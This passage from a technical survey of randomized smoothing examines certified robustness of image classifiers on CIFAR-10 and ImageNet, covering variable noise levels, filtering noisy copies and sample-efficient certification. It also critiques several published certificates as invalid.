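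At σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certifies no images at radius 2.0 only because of the sampling limit. With σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images at that radius, close to the 21% for dual smoothing.

The paper's largest gains, of 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet at radius 0.5, come from a version that cleans the noisy images with a diffusion model before classifying them. This version first recombines the two noisy halves to make the cleaning more effective. Each network's vote then depends on both halves, but the proof requires it to depend on only one. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* justifies this step by arguing that an adversarial perturbation has little influence on the diffusion model, but this is an assumption. Without that assumption, the full length of δ affects each vote and the provable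 radius is smaller by a factor of √2, which removes the advantage over the ordinary formula.

### When valid images fill only part of the space

Gaussian noise pushes many pixels outside the valid range, so a designer might prefer to discard invalid copies and count votes only among the rest. Unlike a fixed projection, this can break the usual guarantee, as Khilji and colleagues showed with a one-dimensional example. They also work out when discarding copies is safe.

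Let K be the set of copies that the designer keeps. Their main positive result is that the ordinary formula still holds for the share of votes among the kept copies if K is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid pixel values is convex. If the image moves a small distance in some direction, the average kept copy moves by that distance multiplied by the variance of the kept copies in that direction and divided by σ². Restricting a Gaussian to a convex set never raises its variance, so the average kept copy never moves farther than the image, which is why the formula still holds. If K consists of two distant pieces, the variance can be far above σ², and a small change in the image can move most of the kept copies from one piece to the other.

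Without convexity, the vote among kept copies does not by itself guarantee any radius. Suppose the filter in the one-dimensional example keeps only values below −100 or above 100, rather than below −1 or above 1. For an image at −0.023, the left label then gets about 99% of the kept votes. The ordinary formula certifies a radius of 2.33 for that share, even though the label changes at zero, 0.023 away.

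Khilji and colleagues offer two certificates for such cases. The first counts discarded copies in the total. It is always valid but gives small radii when the designer discards most copies. The second uses the vote among kept copies and a proven limit on their variance at every point the attacker might reach. In a two-dimensional example where the true boundary is 0.1 away, the first certificate gives a radius of 0.041 and the second gives 0.095. The ordinary formula gives 0.119, which is wrong because it extends past the boundary.

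Neither certificate's formula includes the number of pixels. The analysis takes place in the smallest flat space that contains K, so if all valid images lay in a 1,000-dimensional subspace, only those dimensions would matter, and the guarantee would cover only changes within it. The formulas do not include the subspace's dimension either. They depend on σ, the votes and the variance of the kept copies.

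Dimension can still affect the certified radius through the variance. If the designer knows only the greatest distance D between two points of K, the best general limit on the variance is D²/4. For a non-convex K that stretches from corner to corner of the cube of valid ImageNet images, D is 388, and the limit at σ = 0.5 is about 150,000 times σ². A 99% vote then certifies a radius of about 0.003, compared with 1.16 under ordinary smoothing.

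Sampling is another obstacle. At σ = 0.5, each coordinate of a mid-grey ImageNet image stays within the valid range 68% of the time, so the probability that all 150,528 do is about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰. For the cube, a designer can avoid this problem by drawing each coordinate separately from the valid range, but that may not be possible for a more complicated K.

The image experiments used only CIFAR-10 and newer test sets modelled on it. In the first experiment, Khilji and colleagues kept a noisy copy only if its position along one chosen direction fell within either of two bands. This rule is non-convex, but they could still prove a limit on the variance. Of 2,000 images, the certificate based on variance covered 892 at radius 0.2 and 381 at radius 0.5. A certificate based on counting discarded copies covered 725 at radius 0.2 and none at 0.5. Ordinary smoothing without a filter covered more images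 than either, with 948 at radius 0.2 and 529 at 0.5.

The second experiment examined a published classifier that keeps only the copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. Its released method applies the ordinary formula to the kept votes and gives 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The valid figure is 32%, below the 39% that ordinary smoothing reaches without the filter. Khilji and colleagues searched 128 images from a newer test set and found 12 whose label changed inside the radius that the released method had given.

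## Can the noise level be chosen separately for each image?

Ordinary smoothing uses the same σ for every image. With 100,000 samples no certificate can exceed 3.81σ, so an image that f recognises under heavy noise would benefit from a higher σ. An image whose classification depends on fine detail may keep its correct label only at a lower σ. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* recommends input-dependent noise in its conclusion.

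### Two points with different noise

Suppose f labels a point in the plane "inside" if it lies within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" otherwise, and a designer picks the σ that gives the largest certified radius at each point. At (50, 0), the radius keeps growing as σ increases. With σ = 50, only 0.012% of the noisy copies land in the disc, and the usual formula certifies "outside" to a radius of 183. At the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 does not go higher, because a slightly larger σ shrinks the radius. With σ = 0.25, 99.97% of the copies land in the disc, so the label is "inside". But the origin is only 50 away from (50, 0), within the radius certified as "outside", so that certificate is wrong.

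The radius of 183 would be correct if σ were 50 everywhere, since the smoothed classifier would then output "outside" at the origin too. But the proof assumes that the noise has the same width at x and x + δ, so it doesn't apply if σ changes with the image.

Súkeník and colleagues use this example against a published method that searches for the best σ at each test image. Its designers later had the classifier store every certified image and make its answers on later images agree with earlier certificates. The answers then depend on the order in which images arrive, so two phones running the same classifier could issue contradictory certificates. Súkeník and colleagues also point out that storing images makes the formula unnecessary, because images in the CIFAR-10 test set lie so far apart that a classifier with a memory could give each of them a radius of 4 or 5 without any conflict.

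### Why a 1% change in σ is too much

A valid certificate has to allow for noise of level σ₀ at x and a different level σ₁ at x + δ. Súkeník and colleagues worked out the worst base classifier for this case. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, it assigns the rival label inside a ball, and if σ₁ is larger, it assigns that label everywhere outside a ball. When the two levels are equal, the region with the rival label is a half-space.

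The danger is greatest in high dimension, where a small change in σ can reverse the vote even if the attacker leaves the image unchanged. Noise vectors on an ImageNet image have an average length of about 194.0 at σ = 0.5 and 192.1 at σ = 0.495, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in both cases. If a base classifier returns A when the noise is longer than 193 and B when it is shorter, A gets 99.7% of the vote at σ = 0.5 and 0.3% at σ = 0.495. The two levels are easy to tell apart because each noisy copy contains 150,528 independent draws from which to estimate σ.

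The theorem states that if σ₁ is below σ₀ and

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/d,

no certificate based on p_A can cover x + δ, however short δ is. For small changes, this rules out any reduction in σ by a fraction greater than about √(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d). A similar condition limits increases. The exact limit at zero distance is stricter, at about Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d). The table gives the largest reduction in σ that each limit permits.

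| p_A | CIFAR-10, theorem | CIFAR-10, exact | ImageNet, theorem | ImageNet, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| 0.99 | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.55% | 0.42% |
| 0.999 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.68% | 0.56% |
| 0.99993 | 5.5% | 4.8% | 0.80% | 0.69% |

The p_A in the last row is close to the highest that 100,000 samples can establish. Even at that value, σ on ImageNet cannot be allowed to fall by 1% anywhere inside the certified ball.

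At a positive distance, the limit is tighter still. The worst classifier depends only on the noise along δ and on the squared length of the noise, which behave almost like two independent Gaussians when d is large. A perturbation of length r shifts the first by r/σ standard deviations. Changing σ by a small fraction t shifts the second by about t√(2d). The two shifts combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so A is safe as long as

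(r/σ)² + 2dt² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

Suppose σ changes by at most a fraction κ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certified radius is then approximately

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√(1 + 2dκ²σ²).

Súkeník and colleagues prove in general that, for a given σ and p_A at x, letting σ vary nearby can only reduce the radius. Any gain has to come from choosing a better σ at x. With κ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, letting σ vary reduces the radius by 7% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet.

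Súkeník and colleagues tested a rule that raises σ for images far from their 20 nearest training images, with κ = 0.01 or 0.02. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, it outperformed a fixed σ at base σ values of 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by certifying some images beyond the fixed σ's sampling limit. At 0.5 it generally did worse, which fits the formula, whose penalty grows with κσ. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly. They could not run the method on ImageNet because the probabilities it uses become numerically unstable.

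### More distance in which to vary

Súkeník and colleagues also consider an argument for varying σ. The typical distance between two images grows with the dimension d as √d, so σ can change more from one image to the other.

At a given σ, the greater distance between images in higher dimensions cancels the effect of dimension on how much σ can vary between them. If the pixels of two unrelated images vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the images are about 20 apart at CIFAR-10's size and 137 apart at ImageNet's. If σ is near 0.5 and the designer accepts losing a tenth of the radius, σ can change by 1.2% per unit of distance on CIFAR-10 and by 0.18% on ImageNet. On both datasets, σ can therefore differ by about 27% between the two images.

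But keeping the same ℓ∞ guarantee on larger images requires σ to grow as √d, and a larger σ has to vary more slowly. At ImageNet's size, σ would be 3.5 instead of 0.5, and the permitted difference between the two images would fall to 3.5%. Súkeník and colleagues also conclude that the usable variation between images shrinks as 1/√d.

### Trying several noise levels in turn

These limits apply when σ varies within the certified ball. A designer can instead use a few fixed noise levels and certify the rule that chooses between them. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, start with the highest level, usually σ = 1. If one label has a confirmed majority, the classifier returns it. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25, and abstains if no level produces a confirmed majority. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before classification, so one classifier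 can work at all levels.

An attacker can defeat this cascade in two ways. One is to take away A's majority at the level where the cascade stopped. The other is to give a wrong label a majority at a higher level, so that the cascade stops too early. At level σ′, a label with share p_y needs a shift of at least σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − p_y) to reach one half. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of

σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the minimum of σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − p_y),

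where σ is the stopping level and the minimum covers every wrong label y at every higher level σ′. Suppose A has 99.9% of the vote at σ = 0.25, which alone would give a radius of 0.77. If a wrong label had 40% of the vote at σ = 1, the radius falls to 0.25. If no wrong label had more than 20%, it stays at 0.77. Neither expression contains d, because every comparison is between two clouds of the same width.

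Each bound must allow for sampling error. When the cascade stops at the mth level it tries, each level's interval gets a failure probability of α/m. The stopping level is random, so a strict union bound with three levels allows a total failure probability of about 2.7α. Starting with a smaller α would fix this with little downside. For the wrong labels, Jeong and Shin use Goodman intervals, which rely on a large-sample approximation, so this part of the guarantee is less exact than the Clopper–Pearson bound.

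With 10,000 samples per noise level, an image needs between 10,000 and 30,000 samples in total. On CIFAR-10, the average time was about 1.5 times that of ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, each level took about five minutes per image on eight V100 graphics cards.

The cascade often stops at too high a noise level. If A has 60% of the vote at σ = 1 and 99.9% at σ = 0.25, the cascade stops at σ = 1 and certifies a radius of 0.25, although the radius at σ = 0.25 would be 0.77. Jeong and Shin also describe a rule that takes the vote at every level and picks the level with the largest radius. With two labels and the same winner at every level, the radius this rule can validly certify is the average of the largest and smallest radii, which is 0.51 in this example. They preferred the cascade because this rule always needs samples at every level.

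### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, treat choosing the noise level σ as a classification task. A first network assigns each noisy copy of the image a level from a short list. A second network then classifies new noisy copies made at the level chosen most often. A different method, which splits the image, has the same name.

The first vote chooses σ using an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level, so CERTIFY can give a radius R_σ within which the chosen σ cannot change. Since σ is constant inside that ball, the second classifier's usual certificate R_c is valid there, and the label cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Sun and colleagues credit a different proof technique for avoiding the dimension limit, but the original Gaussian theorem would work equally well once σ is constant in the ball. They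 also checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

Each vote gets a failure probability of α/2. With 10,000 samples per vote, this lowers the sampling limit only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. The method always needs two full sets of samples, but the network that chooses σ is smaller than the classifier. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 on average for the cascade.

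Training takes far more computation. To teach the first network which noise level suits each image, Sun and colleagues had to estimate radii for the ImageNet training images at every level, which took 128 graphics cards 42 hours.

Noise can also vary between pixels. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give each coordinate its own σᵢ and certify every perturbation δ for which the vector of δᵢ/σᵢ is short enough. Their theorem assumes the original and altered images get noise from the same distribution, so if a network chooses the σᵢ from the image, the designer must also show that its choice stays constant across the certified region.

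### Results on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii, with 10,000 samples per vote and α = 0.001. The two papers use different classifiers, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Choice of σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and Shin | Fixed, 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Jeong and Shin | Fixed, 1 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
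| Jeong and Shin | Cascade of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Fixed, 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Fixed, 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Cascade of 0.5 and 1, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Certified choice of 0.5 or 1 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
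| Sun and colleagues | Certified choice, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The cascade helps most clearly on unaltered images, where Jeong and Shin's version is more than twice as accurate as smoothing with a fixed σ of 1. Its two-point lead at radius 2.0 cannot come from choosing σ, because with 10,000 samples only σ = 1 can certify that radius, and at that noise level the cascade gives the ordinary certificate.

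After fine-tuning, the certified choice of σ beats the cascade by three to seven points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but loses by eight at 2.0. To certify a radius of 2.0, the network that picks σ must also choose the same value for at least 97.7% of noisy copies of the image at σ = 1, and many images don't meet this requirement.

Neither method beats a fixed σ of 0.5 at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the fixed classifier had no fine-tuning. But with either method, a single classifier also certifies some images at 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The methods do little for ℓ∞ guarantees, because a guarantee of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and at that radius the network that picks σ could have at most one dissenting vote in 10,000.

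## Can images be certified with fewer samples?

CERTIFY runs the network 100,000 times on every image, even when a few hundred runs would be enough. Some proposed methods draw fewer samples and keep the original guarantee that, for any given image, the noise draws produce too large a radius with probability at most α. Others predict the vote from a handful of runs, and α limits a different kind of error in these methods.

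### Randomized intervals

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than it needs to be. With n noisy copies, there are only n + 1 possible vote counts and therefore n + 1 possible lower bounds. As a result, the chance of overstating p_A equals α for only a few values of p_A and is lower for all others, and the chance is zero if p_A is above α^(1/n).

Voráček removes this slack with one extra random number. Draw W uniformly between 0 and 1. If k of the n copies receive label A, the lower bound is the value of p that solves

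P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

The randomized bound equals the ordinary bound for k votes when W = 1 and for k + 1 votes when W = 0. It is never lower than the ordinary bound and gains at most the equivalent of one extra vote. Its failure probability is exactly α for every p_A. Voráček also proves that no other valid interval is better at excluding values below the true p_A.

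In the earlier example with n = 2 and α = 0.05, the ordinary bound is never wrong if the true p_A is 0.5. The randomized bound is wrong if both copies receive label A, which has probability 0.25, and W is below 0.2. The probability of an error is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the maximum allowed.

After a unanimous vote, the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n), the ordinary bound with α replaced by α/W. With 100,000 samples at α = 0.001, the ordinary bound certifies 3.81σ for every unanimous vote. With the randomized bound, half of unanimous votes certify more than 3.84σ, a tenth certify more than 3.91σ, and 2.4% certify at least 4σ. One in a thousand has W below α, which makes its certified radius infinite. The certified-accuracy curve therefore ends in a short tail instead of a sudden drop. On CIFAR-10, Voráček found the largest difference at high p_A, as the formula predicts.

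The extra radius comes from W and carries no information about the image, so two runs with identical votes can return different radii. Redrawing W until a large radius appears invalidates the guarantee.

### Stopping early without spending α twice

A fixed n wastes samples in two ways. Ten votes may be enough to show that an image can't be certified at the required radius, and the other 99,990 are then wasted. Or all 100,000 votes may fall just short of certifying the image, and the designer can't simply draw more, because the first test has already used up α.

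Checking the ordinary bound after every sample and stopping at the first success invalidates its error guarantee, because each check is another chance to be wrong. If the checking goes on forever, the bound will almost surely exceed p_A at some point. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after every sample such that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p_A. The designer can then stop sampling as soon as the current interval is enough to decide whether to certify the image.

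Voráček's first construction checks only when the sample count reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ samples, the check gets a failure probability of

α/(k(k + 1)).

The kth check is allowed an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These shares (α/2, α/6, α/12, …) add up to α, so by a union bound the total error probability is at most α. Between checks, the most recent interval still applies. The 17th check, at 131,072 samples, gets α/306. For α = 0.001, using α/306 instead of α lowers the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify at that count from 3.88σ to 3.73σ.

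The width of the interval after t samples is at most of order

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

A single interval with t fixed in advance has width of order √(log(1/α)/t), so the freedom to stop at any time adds only the log log t term. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean over an endless series, shows that no confidence sequence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Checking after every sample with a steadily shrinking error allowance would replace log log t with log t, which at t = 131,072 is 11.8 instead of 2.5. In the experiments, Voráček checked each time the sample count grew by 10% rather than each time it doubled.

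The second construction is a betting game in which a gambler bets on the label of each noisy copy, at odds that would be fair if p_A equalled some value p. A stake on A returns 1/p times its size if the copy receives label A, and a stake against A returns 1/(1 − p) times its size otherwise. If p_A equals p, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality a starting fortune of 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. At α = 0.001, the procedure discards p once the fortune reaches 1,000.

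The gambler always stakes everything, putting a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) on A, where H is the number of votes for A among the t copies so far. This share doesn't depend on p, so one set of bets tests every p at once. The values of p not yet discarded form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends. The interval's width is of order √((log(1/α) + log t)/t), which is slightly worse than optimal for large t. The method still does well in practice.

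### What early stopping saves

Early stopping does not remove the sampling limit. If every copy receives label A, the betting method needs 55 copies to certify a radius of σ and about 8,900 to certify 3σ, compared with 40 and 5,100 when the sample count is fixed in advance. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the betting method certifies 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for the fixed count.

The savings come from images whose p_A is far from the threshold for certification. Suppose σ = 1 and we want to test whether an image is robust at radius 0.5, which requires p_A to be above 0.69. An ideal sequential test needs about 230 noisy copies on average if p_A is 0.8, but about 40,000 if p_A is 0.70.

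On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, Voráček measured how many copies each method needed on average to decide whether an image could be certified at a given radius. The fixed-steps method, which Horváth and colleagues published in 2022, tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and gives each attempt a quarter of α.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
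| Growing sample counts | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Fixed steps | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |

These averages depend a good deal on the network. When Voráček retrained it, the betting average at radius 0.5 rose to 2,206.

All of these figures are for testing whether an image can be certified at one preset radius. Measuring the radius itself takes more copies. Both of Voráček's methods needed nearly 200,000 copies per image, twice the standard number, to narrow a two-sided interval for p_A to a width of 0.01.

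Voráček did not test the betting method on ImageNet, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports results for it there. With noise-trained networks at σ = 0.5, betting took 24.9 seconds per image, while the ordinary procedure took 123.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.6% with betting and 45.4% with the ordinary procedure.

Anyone who stops sampling early must also use a confidence bound that accounts for it. Park and colleagues compare their method with a version of early stopping that can stop at any of ten points and then applies the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound with the full α. Strictly, that version guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 10α.

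### Setting the sample count for each image

In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen and colleagues (2022) choose the number of samples, n, separately for each image. According to Voráček, they first make a rough estimate of p_A from a small batch of samples, then use it to calculate how many samples will keep the certified radius within a preset amount of the radius that unlimited sampling would give.

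The designer can limit the loss in certified radius by percentage or by distance. By the normal approximation at α = 0.001, limiting the loss to 5% takes about 7,000 samples if p_A is 0.9 and 96,000 if it is 0.6. Limiting it to 0.05σ takes about 11,000 samples if p_A is 0.9 and 6,000 if it is 0.6. A percentage limit therefore uses most of its samples on images whose radius is tiny anyway.

A poor first estimate doesn't invalidate the certificate if the main batch is fresh, because n is fixed before that batch is drawn. But the loss of radius may exceed the preset limit. Voráček calls this limit a heuristic and notes that a confidence sequence can enforce it by continuing to sample until the interval is narrow enough. The savings on ImageNet look small. In the comparison that timed the betting method, input-specific sampling took 109.9 seconds per image, 11% less than the ordinary procedure,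 and certified 41.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 45.4% for the ordinary procedure.

### A hundredth of the samples for four-fifths of the radius

A designer can also use fewer samples for every image and accept smaller radii. The guarantee still holds because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any number of samples. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, report that cutting the sample count by a factor of 10 or 100 commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. Their intended applications include driving software, where engineers must certify many images again after every update to the network.

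Their explanation relies on the normal approximation described earlier. The loss varies greatly with p_A. The table compares the exact Clopper–Pearson radii at the two sample counts, assuming label A's share of the vote equals p_A.

| p_A | Radius, 100,000 samples | Radius, 1,000 samples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24σ | 0.13σ | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.51σ | 0.39σ | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.83σ | 0.70σ | 15% |
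| 0.9 | 1.26σ | 1.11σ | 12% |
| 0.99 | 2.29σ | 1.98σ | 14% |
| 0.999 | 3.00σ | 2.36σ | 21% |
| Unanimous vote | 3.81σ | 2.46σ | 35% |

So 20% fairly describes the average over images whose top class has a clear but not overwhelming majority. An image below that range, with p_A = 0.52, gets a small radius from 100,000 samples and usually no certificate from 1,000.

When p_A is too close to 1, the normal approximation fails. Seferis and colleagues also replace Φ⁻¹(p) with 5.063(p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135), which never exceeds 5.063, although Φ⁻¹(p) has no upper limit. In this range, the number of samples determines the largest radius that can be certified. With 1,000 samples at σ = 1, that radius is 2.46, so the 12% of ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 3.0 would all lose that certificate. The ℓ∞ guarantee of 2/255 would also be impossible, since it needs a radius of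 3.04.

After a first batch of samples, a designer can also estimate p_A and use the theory to predict the radius that unlimited samples would give. If even that radius is too small, drawing more samples won't help.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* applies this approach to models that respond to images with text. The model must generate a full answer for each noisy copy. If one answer takes two seconds, 100,000 take more than two days and 1,000 take 33 minutes. Counting votes also requires labels, so a second classifier sorts the answers into categories such as harmful and harmless. That classifier's errors limit the radius. If it may mislabel 1% of the answers, even a unanimous vote can't show that more than 99% truly belong to the category, and drawing more samples can't raise the radius for that claim above 2.33σ.

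### Predicting the vote from one run

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It runs the network once on the original image and computes how small changes in the pixels affect the inputs to the last layer. If that effect were exactly linear, Gaussian noise on the pixels would produce roughly Gaussian class scores. The method adds an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights and converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 of these lists, counts how often label A has the highest probability, and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for that count in the usual radius formula.

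Drawing a list takes far less time than running a network. On ImageNet, certification took 10.8 seconds per image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, one CIFAR-10 network needed 1.4 seconds instead of 691, a 494-fold speed-up.

The stated failure probability, however, covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The guarantee would still hold if that distribution gave label A no larger a share than the network's real vote does, but the paper doesn't show this. One theorem bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one implied by Gaussian scores, assuming the scores vary little. It doesn't specify the constant in that bound or address whether the network responds linearly to the noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet image has a length of about 194, which is not a small change. The linear calculation also centres the noisy scores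 on the clean image's scores, so it can't account for noise that pushes most images towards the same wrong label.

The paper's results suggest that the approximation fails badly. At σ = 0.5, with networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certifies 0.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0, and the new method certifies 67.0%. Both figures are meant to measure the share of images for which the network labels more than half of the noisy copies correctly. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies measures that share almost perfectly. If both figures come from the same network, as the comparison implies, nearly all of the new certificates are false. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, with 8.4% for ordinary sampling and 85.4% for the new method. The paper presents the gap as an improvement in certified accuracy.

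### A surrogate with a safety margin

Park and colleagues' RRISE also predicts the vote from the clean image, but it checks the predictions against real votes. They first run the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for every label. A second network, the surrogate, learns to predict these shares from the clean image alone. Let q_A be the share the surrogate predicts for its leading label.

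The surrogate will sometimes be too optimistic, so Park and colleagues subtract a margin m. They take M images that the surrogate has not seen, sample a real vote for each, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the surrogate's leading label. For each image they record how far q_A exceeds that bound. The margin is the excess at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉ from the smallest. With 999 images and γ = 0.05, it is the 950th smallest. A new image then gets the radius

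σΦ⁻¹(q_A − m).

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its excess is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it is larger than m with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability at most β, so q_A − m overstates the true p_A with probability at most β + γ.

Using the same margin m for every image limits the certified radius. Since q_A can't exceed 1, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − m). A margin of 0.01 limits it to 2.33σ, and reaching 3.81σ would require a margin below 0.00007.

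Park and colleagues have no result for full-size ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, with 64 by 64 pixels and σ = 0.1, the surrogate certified 27.4% of images at radius 0, against 28.0% for ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies. They set the total failure probability α to 0.25 for both methods, 250 times the usual 0.001. With this higher α, ordinary sampling also needs only a fifth as many samples to reach a given sampling limit.

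After training, each certificate takes one run of the surrogate instead of 10,000 runs of the base classifier. Preparing one training image takes as much computation as certifying one new image by sampling, so the surrogate saves computation overall only after it has certified about as many images as the training set contains. That is about 100,000 images on Tiny ImageNet, 60,000 on FashionMNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same method would save computation only after about 1.3 million certificates, 26 times the number of images in the validation set.

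### Approving images with a cheap test

Zargarbashi and colleagues use a proxy certificate that gives a yes-or-no answer at a preset radius r instead of estimating a radius. They add noise to the image once and run the network. The answer is yes if the network's confidence in the label exceeds a threshold λ.

To set λ, they run the full sampling certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. An approval can be false only where the full certificate fails, so they count how many of those images the proxy would approve at each λ. They choose the lowest λ for which

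(1 + number of such approvals)/(calibration images + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The right side is below α because an attacker can shift the image to make approval more likely. By the Neyman–Pearson argument behind the Gaussian certificate, a shift of length r can raise an approval probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) to at most α. The probability that an attacked image has a changed label and still gets approval is therefore at most α, averaged over images, calibration sets and noise.

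The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The full certificate uses 2,000 samples.

| Radius | Full certificate | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | None |

The proxy takes one run and choosing the label takes another 50, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. A designer can also fall back on the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This recovers the lost approvals, but it takes an average of 829 runs at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at radius 0.5.

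The proxy fails at radius 0.75 because the calibration set is too small. The left side of the condition can't be smaller than 1/(calibration images + 1), and the right side is 0.0008 at that radius, so the proxy needs at least 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. For a 2/255 guarantee on ImageNet at σ = 1, the minimum is more than 700,000. Large radii now require exponentially many calibration images instead of exponentially many noisy copies. A variant that samples 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image reaches radius 0.75. With a vision transformer, it approved 39% of ImageNet images at that radius, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

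### What fails with probability α

| Method | Event with probability at most α | α used |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY, randomized intervals, confidence sequences | The random draws for one given image produce too large a radius | 0.001 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | Draws from the approximating distribution overstate label A's share of that distribution | 0.001 |
| RRISE | A randomly chosen image gets too large a radius | 0.25 |
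| Proxy certificate | A randomly chosen image, once attacked, has a changed label and still gets approval | 0.05 |

In the first row, the guarantee holds for every image, including the hardest one in the test set and one that an attacker has already altered. Any error comes from unlucky noise samples, and a fresh run will probably correct it. RRISE uses no noise after deployment, so if its radius for an image is too large, it will be too large every time, and an attacker who finds such an image can keep using it.

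Attacked images are also a problem for RRISE, because its guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and images that an attacker has altered do not. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes the image without noise as input, so a small perturbation may inflate q_A. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only the original image to come from the calibration distribution. Their bound then covers the worst perturbation of that image.

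An average over all images is also weaker than an average over the images that receive certificates. If RRISE certified 40% of images, a failure probability of 0.25 would allow up to 62% of those certificates to be wrong, because all the failures could be among the certified images.

The errors can also be concentrated in one group of images. ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of images in its 1,000 classes, so with α = 0.05 a proxy could wrongly approve every image in 50 classes and still satisfy its guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured errors by class on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12. They counted an approval as false if the full certificate rejected the image, which overstates the true error because some rejected images are robust. False approvals made up 2.8% of all images, within the limit. Among approved images, the share was 6.0%, ranging from 3.8% for ships to 12.0% for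 cats and 12.4% for deer. The proxy approves only about a quarter of cats and deer, so their errors have little effect on the overall average, even though an approved deer image is about three times as likely as an approved ship image to be counted as a false approval.

A separate threshold for each class would fix this but would require more calibration images. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each class would need at least 33 images for radius 0.12 and 244 for radius 0.5. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is at least 33,000 and 244,000 images, each of which needs a full sampling certificate first.

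## What has been certified on ImageNet, with and without sampling?

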